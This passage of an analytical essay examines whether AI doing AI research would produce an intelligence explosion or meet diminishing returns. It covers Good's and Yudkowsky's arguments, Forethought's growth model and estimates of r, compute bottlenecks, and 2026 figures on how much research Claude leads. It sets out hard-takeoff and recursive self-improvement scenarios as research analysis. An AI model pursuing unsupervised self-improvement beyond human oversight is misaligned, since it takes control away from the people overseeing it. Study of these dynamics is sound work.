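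A result is still informative when a company has trained for the test, because the puzzle designers withhold the actual games and a model has to infer the rules of each one. But such training makes a sudden gain on ARC-AGI-3 weaker evidence of a sudden gain in induction generally. It also affects Epoch's index, which combines published tests. Companies were training for such tests well before 2024, however, so this could explain the acceleration since then only if they had become much better at it.

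Unsolved problems in mathematics are harder to train for because nobody has the answers. In 2025 Lambert doubted that training on known tasks would lead to discoveries, and the proofs of 2026 are evidence against that view. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki says OpenAI had been giving open problems to its models for more than a year. After an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. This is a company's account of its own success, but it describes the clearest sudden gain in the record. Steady improvement would also produce this pattern, since a proof has many steps and one mistake ruins it. A model whose reasoning was slowly becoming more reliable could fail at such problems for a year and then solve several in a few weeks.

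## Whether AI research done by AI would accelerate or meet diminishing returns

The AI models that began to solve open mathematical problems in 2026 also do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. This may answer one of the 2011 objections to a hard takeoff, that nobody had demonstrated an optimiser whose improvements did not dwindle. Unlike a compression program or a genetic algorithm, an AI that improves AI provides more or better researchers with each improvement. But research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

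### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's question

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine.

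The conclusion also requires a premise about the size of the improvements. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving, the total improvement is only about 21%. Yudkowsky's central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is how much additional intelligence an AI gains, and can reinvest, when it uses its intelligence to develop faster computers or better algorithms.

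Yudkowsky describes three possible answers using k, which in a nuclear pile is the number of further splittings each splitting causes. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. If it is slightly above 1, AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth gradually speeds up. If it is far above 1, the first AI to get sustained returns soon leaves everyone else behind. In support of the third answer, he points out that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could.

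### How a loop can speed up on fixed hardware

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyze the question with a standard model of economic growth. They assume that AI can do all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed, so only software improves.

Their simplest example starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of the software's efficiency takes two papers, and so two months. The same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs can write them in a month and a half, and if the number of papers required keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes 75%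 as long as the last.

The general version is

efficiency = (cumulative research effort)^r,

in suitable units, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many AIs are doing the research, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. That is 1.35 times as long if r is 0.7, the same time if r is 1, and 0.85 times as long if r is 1.3. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

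| r | Fifth doubling takes | Time to 32-fold efficiency | Tenth doubling takes | Time to 1,024-fold efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 98 days | 296 days | 435 days | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 30 days | 150 days | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1.3 | 16 days | 112 days | 7 days | 162 days |

Progress speeds up in the last row without any key insight. Research still has diminishing returns, since each doubling of efficiency takes 1.7 times as much research as the last, but the number of researchers doubles each time. The formula gives infinite efficiency after 203 days, but in reality r would have to fall as software approached the limits of what the chips could do. Forethought sees no reason to expect those limits to lie just above human level.

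This is an acceleration rather than a jump. In the last row, the fifth doubling is less than three days shorter than the fourth. Even someone who measured efficiency only at the start and after 162 days would not find a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. Forethought estimates that efficiency currently doubles about every six months, so ten doublings equal five years of progress. Subtracting the 162 days leaves about 4.6 years, less than the ten years the standard requires.

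Progress can be fast at first even if it later fizzles out. At r = 0.7, software improves 32-fold in the first ten months, which Forethought considers roughly comparable to a year of current progress from software, hardware and spending combined.

The loop would probably also start gradually. AI will be able to do most research tasks before it can do all of them, and the first system to match human experts may be very expensive to run. If it took several thousand seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

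### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because the same definition applies when people do the research. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. For example, r is 1.5 if efficiency doubles every eight months and research effort doubles every twelve.

Forethought mostly uses estimates by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. Epoch AI's central estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT. These figures leave out improvements that make a model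 more capable instead of cheaper, and gains from the software around it. Eth and Davidson think that correcting for each omission could double the estimate, and they put r between 1 and 4.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also counts the computing power used for experiments as research effort. It assumes that efficiency triples each year and that staff and experimental computing power each roughly triple too. That makes r about 1, which is the boundary.

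The estimate of r is very sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1, and an estimate of 1.5-fold a year for small models, which would make r about 0.4. Research effort may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on AI coding tools used internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort now grew ninefold a year while efficiency still tripled, r would be 0.5.

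### Whether experiments need more chips

The historical estimates of r come from a period when computing power grew enormously. Perhaps most of the discoveries were possible only because more chips allowed more and larger experiments. If so, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. It looks at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. σ measures how easily companies can replace one with the other. It is the percentage by which they increase computing per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, extra researchers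 can largely make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress. The only exception, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible, is if discoveries become so much easier as software improves that even a fixed number of human researchers would cause an intelligence explosion.

The first model gave 2.58, which would allow an explosion. The second assumed that useful experiments must be about as large as the best current models, so each experiment gets more expensive as the models grow. It gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

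The data are too weak to choose between these results. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. They acknowledge that this amounts to holding the number of large experiments constant, which by itself pushes the second estimate towards zero. The true ratio may be very different. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development computing on experiments in 2024 and 10% on final training runs.

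The dispute is mainly about how large an experiment has to be. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If AI researchers could usually work at that scale, the chips needed for one full-sized experiment could run 1,000 small ones. Forethought adds that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that careful researchers could catch mistakes beforehand and stop an experiment as soon as its result was clear.

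However, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so small experiments would have understated it. On fixed hardware, there might also be few discoveries left that only work at a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have produced so many such methods because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed number of chips, they might have looked for other methods. Forethought allows for the bottleneck by lowering its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, a range consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion.

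In practice, the number of chips will probably keep growing. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that this second loop already operates inside AI companies. It is slower than the software loop because data centres take time to build, but it could keep progress going even if software improvements alone would not.

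### How long each cycle takes

Developers have to train a better AI before it can do research, and training can take months. Forethought replies that they could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computation.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time each cycle takes rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise, progress can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations improve efficiency by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Efficiency rises 1,024-fold in a year and grows even faster after that, but it remains finite at every later date.

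The first nuclear reactor shows how much the delay can matter. In December 1942 its k reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, and without them k would have been below 1. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

AI research probably has fast and slow cycles too. Developers can improve the software around a model in days, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but what the model has already learned limits how much this can help. The week-long doublings in the table would require either a long series of these improvements or training runs that take less than a week.

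### The objection from computational complexity

Yudkowsky also sets out the most general argument for a fizzle, which is that for most interesting tasks in computer science, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power. Searching through every possible program is an example. An AI that put w units of work into improving itself would so get back only about log(w) units. If w is a million, the return is about 20 units, using base-2 logarithms. Reinvesting those 20 along with the original million would raise the return by only 0.00003 units.

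One weakness of this argument is that it relies on the hardest cases. Satisfiability is NP-hard, yet solvers for it had the highest r of any field Epoch AI studied.

The argument also leaves out how the gains affect the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training a model with 2.7 times as much computing power adds about 6.5 points to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the logarithmic return that the objection describes. But if each point raises research productivity by a fixed percentage, productivity grows exponentially with the score, and this offsets the logarithm. At about 15% a point, 6.5 points multiply productivity by about 2.7, as much as the computing power. Predicting whether research will accelerate therefore requires measuring how much each point raises researchers' productivity, as well as knowing how complex the task is.

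If one-way functions exist, no AI could become a fast universal predictor, however much it improved itself. But this limit from complexity theory has little bearing on how quickly an AI could get better at ordinary research.

### How much of the research AI already does

Most of the available figures come from the companies. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it carries it out from start to finish under human supervision. Anthropic also says that more than 90% of the work now involves AI as leader or collaborator.

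These shares do not directly measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, progress would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI made 90% of the work twice as fast, progress would be 1.8 times as fast. The tasks that AI leads may also be easier, and some may be tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do.

Other measures of productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff, in a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. METR's own survey of technical workers gave 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code don't measure discoveries. Anthropic also compared choices about what to do next in AI research, and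 Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This comparison tests research judgment more directly, though it is also Anthropic's own.

Ramez Naam found that AI falls far short of its benchmark results in everyday use at OpenAI and Google, which is a reason to discount the larger figures. But his finding concerns how much an AI can do unaided, so it doesn't rule out a large gain in speed when people check the work often.

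### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues use the 15% threshold to test whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped programmers. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Reaching 15% per point would have required roughly a tenfold gain. They conclude that the loop is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

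They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and staff are only one input to research, so the true value per point may be well below 9%. But the 15% threshold assumes that r is 1. If efficiency were growing tenfold a year, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below their estimate. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was a very loose first draft and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

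A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. With a return of 9% against a threshold of 15%, each unit of progress leads to another 0.6 units. If people and new chips alone would produce one unit a year, the loop would raise the pace until it settled at 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 units a year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold from its own model, and finds that progress can be rapid below the threshold and that a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible.

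METR's November investigation of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about 1.9 times as fast as before, which fits either case. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that researchers think about 80% of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research. If the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old one without that help. A loop in which each unit of progress leads to another 0.4 units would explain the difference, but so would a stronger loop that had only recently started. We could tell the two apart by seeing whether the pace levels off or keeps rising by more than the growth in staff and chips can explain.

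The result was higher than some specialists had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that six weeks earlier Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had put the figure at 1.5 or more. METR saw no bottleneck or steep diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't check the part of the report that matters most for predicting whether the acceleration will last.

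The commentator Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic had acknowledged the possible doubling and so had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But people use that term in several ways. According to METR, some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, others require growth faster than exponential, and Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a fully autonomous process. A doubled pace shows feedback, but people still supervise the work, and one change of pace does not establish lasting growth faster than exponential.

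The acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose cost comes from two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the cost, making the improvable process ten times as efficient makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient, and making it 100 times as efficient raises that only to 1.98. After that, progress depends on the process that AI can't improve. Writing faster code for existing chips is probably something AI can improve, because a computer can check the result at once. A new architecture is harder to check, since it may take a large training run to find out whether it works.

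In June, the cognitive scientist Marcus made a broader version of this objection in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, arguing that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control and that general intelligence would require new ideas. The proofs of 2026 weaken the claim that AI cannot contribute new ideas, at least in mathematics, but he may be right that optimising code will not supply what present systems lack. If a key insight is missing, automated research could find it sooner by testing many more unusual designs. The discovery would then follow a period of acceleration, when companies had more efficient software and more chips to apply it to.
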